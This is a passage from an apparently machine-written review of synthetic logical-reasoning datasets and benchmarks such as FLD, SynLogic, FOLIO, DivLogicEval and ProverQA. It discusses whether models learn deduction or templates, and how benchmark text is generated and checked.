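| None | 42.8 | 60.7 | 47.9 |
| RuleTaker | 46.8 | 61.3 | 50.1 |
| FLD | 51.6 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| FLD×2 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| FLD×2 with 100 words | 52.2 | 59.4 | 51.4 |
| FLD×2 with one template per formula | 52.2 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| FLD×2 with two inference rules | 50.4 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| FLD×2 without distractors | 49.9 | 59.3 | 50.6 |

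Cutting the vocabulary from 100,000 words to 100 left the logic score unchanged at 52.2%, and so did cutting the templates from dozens of expressions to one. For these two features, the table doesn't support Morishita and colleagues' conclusion that each feature is indispensable.

The small falls in the overall average are probably not due to the missing words and templates either, but to something else about the runs with reduced corpora. Accuracy on the "Other" tests fell by about two points in every reduced version, whatever was missing. Those tests make up nine of the 31 benchmarks, so this fall lowers the average by 0.6 points, which is nearly all of the loss in the versions with fewer words or templates. The same model scored 61.3% on those tests after training on RuleTaker, which has few words, few templates and two inference rules.

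None of these experiments limits both vocabulary and templates, though. The version with 100 words still has dozens of templates, and the version with one template still has 100,000 words. Either kind of variety may be enough to stop a model from fixating on the wording. A corpus without either would be the closest match to RuleTaker's language with FLD×2's logic. The logic average also mixes templated tests such as RobustLR with handwritten FOLIO and exam questions, so losses on some could cancel gains on others.

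### A grammar that writes English and logic together

Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, generates problems from a grammar, whereas RuleTaker and FLD build or search for proofs with purpose-written code. Each grammar rule in Sileo's generator, Unigram, produces two strings at once, one in English and one in a formal language that provers can read. Unigram starts with an empty sentence and repeatedly fills the leftmost gap with a randomly chosen rule of the right type. Constraints reject unwanted results such as "Mary likes Mary". An existing prover then labels the finished problem. For example, the label is entailment if the premises and the negated hypothesis can't all be true together.

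Since the prover does the logic, adding an expression only takes a new grammar rule. Unigram-FOL, the dataset Sileo generated this way, includes "unless", "only if" and "otherwise", as well as statements about everyone in a room. Sileo used GPT-4 to help write 150 properties meant to be independent, such as "enjoys wildlife photography". LogicNLI, by contrast, treats "ugly" and "ugliest" as unrelated, as Sileo points out.

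He trained DeBERTa on 40,000 examples from each of several generators, then tested it on FOLIO, which is written by people, and on ConTRoL, a general inference test with long passages. The table shows results for the smaller of two DeBERTa models.

| Training corpus | FOLIO (%) | FOLIO after training on FOLIO (%) | ConTRoL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 74.3 | 46.2 |
| RuleTaker | 55.1 | 71.3 | 36.0 |
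| LogicNLI | 50.5 | 69.3 | 38.4 |
| FLD | 59.9 | 72.3 | 38.2 |
| Unigram-FOL | 64.4 | 78.2 | 42.8 |

A fifteen-point gain on a human-written test, without training on any FOLIO examples, is good evidence that models can learn more from generated problems than their wording. But every corpus lowered accuracy on ConTRoL, and the three older ones slightly lowered the model's FOLIO score once it had also trained on FOLIO. For the larger DeBERTa, however, adding a generated corpus to FOLIO training raised the FOLIO score from 70.0% to between 73.3% and 82.2%, depending on the corpus.

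The generators differ in their logic as well as their language, so the table doesn't show that Unigram-FOL's English caused its lead. When Sileo replaced the realistic properties with LogicNLI's adjectives, accuracy on FOLIO fell by two points, or about four questions. Accuracy rose by two to three points on two of the other three tests, including one built from adjectives. Rewriting LogicNLI's grammar in Unigram had a larger effect, raising FOLIO accuracy from 50.5% to 57.4%.

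The best result came from combining generators. The larger DeBERTa scored 63.4% on FOLIO after training on Unigram-FOL, 60.9% after FLD and 78.2% after both. The combined training set was also larger, since it included all 100,000 Unigram-FOL examples, so some of the roughly 15-point gain over Unigram-FOL alone may come from the extra data.

### Sentence patterns as cues

Other experiments show that a model can learn to use a sentence pattern as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts such as "Paris, France". Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. When they swapped the patterns between types, the largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. This model has 13 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 93% when they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites.

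This is a warning for templated logic, where a pattern can correlate with a label in the same way. In JustLogic, for instance, the label for a bare statement is usually Uncertain. Still, the experiment made the pattern unusually informative. The sentences were deliberately neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so the pattern was often the only sign of which fact was being asked for. The models also needed more than grammar, since the largest one scored only 13% when random words filled the usual pattern.

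The evidence from ordinary models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, using prompts from a public collection with some words replaced by synonyms. Its accuracy was 69% with patterns they classed as familiar and 36% with the rest. But they classed a pattern as familiar for a given item if the model had answered that item correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym of it, so a gap would appear even if GPT-4o had learned no association. They note that they can't confirm GPT-4o trained on those prompts, and they tested no reasoning models.

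### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Since 2025, most work of this kind has used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a puzzle, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This training includes no worked proofs, so the model has no stock phrasing to copy in its reasoning, although the puzzles still come from templates.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote generators and checkers for 35 types of puzzle, from Sudoku to bracket matching, each with its own prompt template. They took many of the types from existing benchmarks, including KOR-Bench and BBEH, but had to write their own generators because most of the benchmarks' generators weren't public. They also checked that no generated item was identical to a test item. A model trained on these puzzles could still have practised the same types of puzzle that the benchmarks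 test.

The most useful comparison in the SynLogic paper is between two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained for the same number of steps, one on maths and code and the other on the same mixture with SynLogic data added.

| Benchmark | Maths and code (%) | With SynLogic (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning) | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| KOR-Bench (rule-based puzzles) | 58.6 | 65.0 | 6.4 |
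| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 34.5 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 | 1.2 |

The two benchmarks that share puzzle types with SynLogic gained the most. The others gained one to two points. AIME has 30 questions, so its gain of 1.3 points is less than half a question. Much of the larger gains may therefore come from practice on familiar puzzles. Liu and colleagues also report that training a base model on SynLogic alone raised its AIME score from 4.5% to 19.6%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model scores 10.0%, so part of the increase probably comes from learning to answer questions at all.

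Later researchers have tried to increase the number of puzzle types. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed templates allow only small variations on each problem. Their system rewrites the specifications of whole puzzle families, which increased the number of families from 400 to 953. In comparisons at equal size, the new data was more useful for training than the old. *ReSyn* (2026) likewise reports that adding more kinds of task was particularly effective.

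Some gains reach tests that look nothing like the puzzles. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no maths. They measured the share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts:

- Before training: 16%
- After imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions: 23%
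- After ordinary reinforcement learning as well: 29%
- With an added reward for unusual correct solutions: 36%

Learning grid templates can't explain a 20-point gain on olympiad problems. The gains between individual training stages are less certain, since a difference of six or seven points on 100 problems could be chance. The overall gain may not come from better deduction, because after the imitation stage the model had also started to check its work and try out hypotheses on maths problems, which it had hardly done before.

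### Results that separate deduction from templates

Transfer to maths or FOLIO counts against the view that models learn only templates, but it could also come from a general improvement in how models work through problems. Testing whether the logic in the training data matters requires varying the logic while keeping the style of the language the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, come close to doing this with a generator called ScaleLogic. Its problems use fixed templates and made-up words. Each problem offers several conclusions, each with its own proof, and the program damages one premise in every proof except one. The model therefore has to search for a missing link and can't just pick the conclusion with the most support. The simplest version has only "if … then" rules, and four further versions add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

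Reinforcement learning on the richest version of ScaleLogic raised average accuracy on eight maths and reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. Gains from the simpler versions were smaller and levelled off early. The richer versions are also harder and need a few extra sentence patterns, so the logic isn't the only difference. But if a model had learned only ScaleLogic's templates, richer rules should not have improved its maths more. Together with FLD's ablations, these results suggest that a wider range of logic in the training data matters more than a wider range of words.

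The opposite test keeps the problems and changes the language. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) trained a model on puzzles in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the model then solved natural-language versions about as well as one trained on natural language. This is weaker evidence against template learning than it appears, because the Prolog puzzles were made from the test puzzles, and the model could have carried over answers as well as a method.

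Even a model that has learned a sound method may not use it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a function and asked for inputs that produce a given output. After reinforcement learning, the model got about 90% right on functions it hadn't seen, usually by working backwards through the code. When the outputs were longer, or the inputs and outputs differed in length, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried one guess after another. Its accuracy was 6% when the lengths differed, although the prompt format was the same.

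Adding training problems with exactly one solution almost doubled the use of the better method on the harder tests and raised accuracy considerably. These problems resembled the tests less than the original training data did, since the tests ask for several solutions. The model trained only on the original data had learned real deduction. Testing it on new items of the usual difficulty would have confirmed this, but would not have shown how easily it stopped using deduction.

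## Building logic benchmarks with more varied language

Designers can get more varied English than RuleTaker's from people, from a collection of existing sentences or from a language model. The English has to keep the meaning of the underlying formula, because the formula determines the label. The table compares four ways of producing such English.

| Method | Benchmark | Main cost | Typical fault |
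|---|---|---|---|
| People write the items | FOLIO | About 41 minutes of work per item | Few items, some errors in the logic |
| Existing sentences replace the symbols | DivLogicEval, JustLogic | Writing phrasings and repairing grammar | Odd text, and sentences that do not quite match |
| A language model writes the text from formulas | ProverQA | Computing time | Text that no longer expresses the formula |
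| As above, then a model translates the text back and a prover checks the label | QMFOLBench | More computing time, for repeated attempts | Errors that leave the label unchanged |

### FOLIO and the cost of writing by hand

FOLIO has 487 stories, each a set of premises. People wrote 304 of them from scratch, using random Wikipedia pages for ideas. For the other 183, a program chained valid syllogisms into an abstract template, and people chose the subject matter and wrote the sentences. These stories account for 682 of the 1,435 conclusions, so nearly half of FOLIO's items began as templates.

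Schoelkopf and colleagues used the patterns because writers found it slow and difficult to invent complicated logic. GPT-4 got 75.4% of the conclusions right for the Wikipedia stories and 53.1% for the pattern-based ones, which usually need five to eight premises instead of one to five. Without patterns to follow, people seem to write natural sentences but fairly easy problems.

The work took 980 hours, or about 41 minutes per conclusion. At that rate, 10,000 conclusions would take about 6,800 hours. Part of the 980 hours went to rewriting the 39.2% of stories that contained factual errors or bias.

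Writers also attached a formula to every sentence, and an inference engine confirmed that the formulas were well formed and produced the stated labels. People checked whether each formula matched its sentence, which the engine cannot do. They also added premises that the writers had taken for granted, such as the rule that if place A is in place B and B is in place C, then A is in C. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that some typos and reasoning errors remained in FOLIO.

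Even with natural wording, ordinary readers often disagreed with the labels. Computer science students who knew formal logic agreed with 95.98% of the test labels, while high-school and community-college students agreed with 61.82%. The second group may have reasoned less well or read the sentences less formally than the labels require.

### DivLogicEval's borrowed sentences

DivLogicEval avoids most of this labour by borrowing sentences that people have already written. Its 12,589 multiple-choice questions ask which option follows from a passage, which one does not, or which premise is missing. Chung and colleagues built the passages from three implication rules:

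- (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A)
- (¬(A ∧ B) → C) → (¬A → C)
- ((A ∨ B) → C) → (A → C)

The last rule, for example, means that if either A or B is enough for C, then A alone is enough. A solver sorts the options into those that follow from the passage and those that do not. The program discards correct options that follow from a single premise.

The program then replaces each letter with a whole sentence from SNLI or MultiNLI. To negate a sentence, it finds the verb and inserts "didn't" or a similar word. GPT-3.5 writes the templates that join the sentences, based on a few examples, and then corrects the grammar.

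To stop GPT-3.5 from rewriting too much, the program kept a repaired fragment only if the longest unbroken stretch of text it shared with the original was more than half the length of the longer version. But a small change can still reverse the meaning. Changing "She didn't die because of the fall" to "She did die because of the fall" would pass, because the shared stretch is 71% of the longer sentence's length. People reviewed the repairs in the 900 test items, which should catch such cases, but the other 11,689 items did not get this review.

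### One formula carried through

For example, the premises (A ∨ B) → C and C → D together entail A → D. The sentences below are made up in the style of DivLogicEval's sources.

| Symbol | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A man repairs a bicycle. |
| B | The committee meets on Friday. |
| C | Two children eat oranges. |
| D | The castle has no roof. |

With a template for each premise, the passage becomes: "Once a man repairs a bicycle or the committee meets on Friday, two children eat oranges. If two children eat oranges, the castle has no roof." The correct option is "If a man repairs a bicycle, the castle has no roof." The logic is sound and the sentences are grammatical, but nobody would write a passage like this.

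DivLogicEval adds variety by using different sentences for the same letter. For example, the first premise might end with "two children eat oranges" and the second begin with "If children eat fruit". The argument still works, because two children who eat oranges are children eating fruit. If the two sentences are swapped, the argument fails, because the children eating fruit might be eating apples. The solver still marks the option as correct, because both sentences are represented by the letter C.

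Replacing a sentence from an inference dataset with one it entails can change an item's correct answer, because the entailment often does not hold in reverse. In the one item that Chung and colleagues print in full, a large crowd waiting at a bus terminal becomes people forming a line, and a man playing the saxophone in a temple-like setting becomes a man playing an instrument inside. The answer stays the same after these changes, but the construction method does not guarantee this.

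JustLogic avoids this problem by repeating each sentence word for word. Its sentences come from GenericsKB-Best, a collection of just over a million simple statements such as "fertilizers contain phosphorus". The generator has 16 phrasings for a plain statement, 15 for a negation, 11 for a conditional and 8 for "or". An argument with one "or" and two conditionals can therefore be worded in 8 × 11 × 11 = 968 ways using the same sentences. But all arguments use the same 50 phrasings, which a model could learn from the public generator. Adding a connective takes little work; for "and", Chen and colleagues wrote twelve more phrasings.

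Chen and colleagues also used truth tables to check the logic of all 7,000 items. Every set of premises entailed its intended conclusion, and every inference step was valid (28,000 steps, based on the published counts). The stated label was correct for 6,972 items, or 99.6%. They do not explain the other 28, which are probably Uncertain items. Those items ask about a sentence from outside the argument, which the premises may occasionally prove or disprove.

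The audit covers only the formulas, not the English. One of JustLogic's phrasings for a conditional begins "One may reasonably assume that if". A careful reader could take this as a guess rather than a premise, and reasonably answer Uncertain where the label is True.

### DivLogicEval scores for people and 2024 models

Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on 60 DivLogicEval items. The models Chung and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did far worse.

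| | No worked examples (%) | Three worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Students (60 items) | 86.7 | – |
| o1-preview (40 items) | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.6 | 30.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The comparison between models and students is not entirely fair, because the published prompt required a letter "without explanation". Most models therefore had to answer at once, while the students could work the problem out. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, which may explain much of its lead. Its scores also have a standard error of up to eight points because there are only 40 items.

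The scores are a poor guide to current models. On JustLogic, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-4o by 23 points. Many older tests no longer separate the best models. *HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a harder Chinese logic benchmark, reports that three frontier models differ by at most three points on five of seven existing reasoning tests.

The students' result also suggests that most of the labels are correct. People who could solve the symbolic version could hardly have scored 86.7% on the English questions if many of the labels were wrong. The remaining 13.3% may include both faulty questions and students' mistakes. Asking the students to explain the answers that were marked wrong would help to tell these apart.

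### ProverQA and text written by a language model

Qi and colleagues wanted sentences that fit together, which borrowed sentences cannot provide. Their benchmark, ProverQA, has 1,500 items with proofs of one to nine steps. A program produces each item in three stages:

1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a short background story about a character. The program supplies a name, such as Sawyer, and a keyword from WordNet, such as "elegant".
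2. The program builds the logic backwards from the statement to be judged. It picks a rule that could support the statement, uses a prover called Prover9 to work out which facts the rule needs, and then looks for rules to support those facts.
3. Llama gives each symbol a meaning that suits the story and writes the sentences.

The formula (A ∨ B) → C might now become "If Sawyer teaches dance or plays the violin, he performs in public." The sentence reads like ordinary English, and the whole problem is about one person. Producing each item also takes no human labour.

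The last stage is the weak point, because Llama writes the final sentences after the prover has run. Zheng and colleagues object that it is unclear whether the text preserves the logic, and the published method has no step to verify this.

ProverQA even changes the logic of some rules on purpose. Llama writes each rule in two versions, one about everyone and one about the character, and uses the general version if it agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" does not, so that rule applies only to the character, Sawyer. A general rule still gives the right conclusions about Sawyer, but it also covers the other people the program adds as distractions. If one of them breaks the rule, the premises contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. Running the prover again on the finished premises would detect the contradiction.

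### Translating the text back

QMFOL, the generator behind QMFOLBench, checks that each item's label still holds after its formulas are turned into text. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think receives the formulas and a topic, gives each symbol a meaning and writes the sentences. It then translates those sentences back into formulas, and the theorem prover Vampire works out their label. QMFOL keeps the item if this label matches the original. Otherwise, the model writes the text again, and QMFOL drops the item after too many failures.

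The check depends on a good translator. Zheng and colleagues first tried GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, but their translations often didn't follow the meanings assigned to the symbols. In Schoelkopf and colleagues' earlier tests on FOLIO, GPT-4 produced well-formed formulas about 93% of the time, but without worked examples its formulas gave the right label for only 51.7% of conclusions.

Even with a better translator, matching labels do not prove that a sentence means the same thing as its formula. Suppose the formula means "every student who passed the exam may graduate", and the model writes "Only students who passed the exam may graduate." The new sentence makes passing necessary but not sufficient. If the model makes the reverse mistake when translating the sentence back into logic, it recovers the original formula. Vampire then confirms that Marta, who passed, may graduate, although a careful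 reader of the sentence would answer Unknown.

An altered sentence can also go undetected when the back-translation is perfect, because the change may not affect the label. For example, the formula may require A or B while the text requires both. If the premises supply both, the label is True either way. The label is correct for the text, but the item is no longer the problem the designer intended, and its proof may be longer or shorter than recorded.

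The check is weakest for items labelled Unknown. A garbled premise usually breaks a chain of reasoning. This changes the answer to a True item to Unknown, so the check catches the error, but the answer to an Unknown item generally stays the same and the item passes.

Retrying adds to the problem, because with three labels a garbled item can pass by luck. Let g be the chance that the model writes a given problem correctly, and suppose a garbled text gets each label equally often. Then

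share of accepted items that are garbled = ((1 − g)/3) / (g + (1 − g)/3)

The share is 3.6% when g = 0.9, but 44% for an awkward problem with g = 0.3. The errors would therefore be concentrated in the most complicated items.

Zheng and colleagues knew that translation errors could cancel out. They inspected 50 random items by hand and found no inconsistencies. This is reassuring, but a fair number of errors could remain. If 5.8% of the benchmark's 2,880 items were faulty, or nearly 170, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty items about one time in twenty.

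### What varied English costs

More varied phrasing produces more sentences that people read differently from the logical formulas assigned to them. FOLIO's reviewers removed ambiguous wording where they could, and Schoelkopf and colleagues concede that this made the language less varied.

In formal logic, the negated conditional "It is not the case that if the museum is shut, the tram runs" entails that the museum is shut, but few readers would draw that conclusion. Sileo barred conditionals inside negations and inside other conditionals because they are counter-intuitive. JustLogic allows them, and one of its published examples has the form ¬(A → B) → ¬C. Ozeki and colleagues found that models differ in how far they follow formal logic rather than everyday judgement, so such an item may partly test which of the two a model follows.

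Realistic content also lets a model use knowledge from its training. ProverQA's general rules have to agree with common sense, so a model may guess some of them without reading the premises. The help is limited because a model can't infer specific facts from common sense, such as whether Sawyer plays the violin.

JustLogic's sentences are all true in reality, but its arguments often "prove" them false. Chen and colleagues compared how five models did on conclusions that were true in the real world and on those that were false, and found no consistent difference. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on the false ones, and o1-mini did somewhat better.

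A related worry is that models have probably already read the public sentences a benchmark borrows. Chung and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on SNLI and MultiNLI, which raised its accuracy by 12.7 points on SNLI but only 1.2 points on DivLogicEval, from 26.9% to 28.1%. Familiarity with the sentences did not help much because the answer depends on how the program joined them.

Qi and colleagues added names and keywords to their prompts because language models otherwise write repetitive stories. The keywords vary the subject matter more directly than the sentence structure. In QMFOL, the sentence structure repeats because the prompt prescribes it.

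The model that writes a benchmark's text may also have an advantage when tested on it. ProverQA shows no sign of this. Its writing model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 90.4%, 73.2% and 46.8% on the easy, medium and hard sets when it reasoned in steps, slightly below GPT-4o on each. QMFOLBench has a more specific risk, because it keeps only items that DeepSeek-V3.2-Think translated back to the right label. This filter favours sentences that DeepSeek interprets as intended, and DeepSeek is one of the models tested.

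Fine-tuning gives some idea of how much a generator's patterns matter. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on separate ProverQA problems, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 90.6% on ProverQA's medium set, but only from 63.6% to 68.6% on FOLIO, which people wrote. The model may have made the larger gain by learning ProverQA's style, its types of proof, or both.

### The case for plain templates

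When a model fails on a plainly worded problem, the cause is easier to identify. "If someone is quiet and smart then they are furry" has one reading, so a model that cannot apply it is failing at deduction. A wrong answer on DivLogicEval is harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored about seven points higher when given the formulas instead of the sentences, so some of its mistakes probably came from misreading the sentences.

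Success on plainly worded problems is less informative than failure, since the model may have trained on the same templates. Plain templates are therefore useful for finding failures of deduction, but they are a poor basis for claims about reasoning in English generally.

A test with plain wording can still be hard. GPT-4o's accuracy on ProverQA's hard set rose from 50.0% to 62.4% when Qi and colleagues removed the distractions and put the premises in the order of the proof. A designer can make a templated benchmark harder by adding distractions and shuffling the premises, without changing the phrasing. The labels remain as reliable as the prover, and the text doesn't pick up a language model's style.

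Plain templates may be most useful as a control, with each plain item paired with one that poses the same problem in more varied language. A model that often fails both versions probably has trouble with the logic and not just the language.

### Checks for a benchmark designer

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the prover again on the finished premises and test whether they contradict each other | General rules that clash with facts about other people |
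| Compare every back-translated sentence with its own formula, using a different model or a person | "Only" in place of "every", and other errors that leave the label unchanged |
| Test whether alternative sentences imply each other in both directions | "Two children eat oranges" standing in for "children eat fruit" |
| Test whether the meanings of the symbols are independent | Properties that conflict or overlap, such as "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" |
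| Search for the shortest proof | Items that are easier than their recorded depth |
| Have trained readers answer a sample and explain their disagreements | Phrasings that people read differently from the formula |
| Ask the questions without the premises | Answers that world knowledge gives away |
| Train simple classifiers on the statements and on counts of logical words | Artifacts in the wording or the sampling |
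| Measure repeated part-of-speech patterns | A large vocabulary in a few stock sentences |
| Have two or more models write the text, and report scores for each writer | An advantage for the model that wrote the test |

QMFOLBench's largest problems have at least 41 properties, which makes at least 820 pairs to test for independence, so a language model would have to do the first pass. Searching for short proofs takes less work and is worthwhile, because Sileo found ProofWriter items with a recorded depth of five whose premises already contained the statement to be proved. Designers can also easily copy his method of training a classifier on counts of logical operators and discarding the neutral items that it identifies most confidently.

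Checking items by hand requires a sample of more than 50. If 300 random items contain no faults, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The sample should include plenty of Unknown items and long problems, where back-translation is least reliable.

Benchmark designers can separate the effect of wording from other changes by adapting an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who added "and" to JustLogic. They generated 350 problems in three versions with matching proofs, statements and labels: the original, one padded with irrelevant premises, and one that used "and" and was as long as the padded version. Averaged over six models, adding "and" lowered accuracy by 1.0 point compared with the padded version, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.9. Using varied English in place of "and" would show how much the wording lowers a model's accuracy,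 separately from the effect of longer text.
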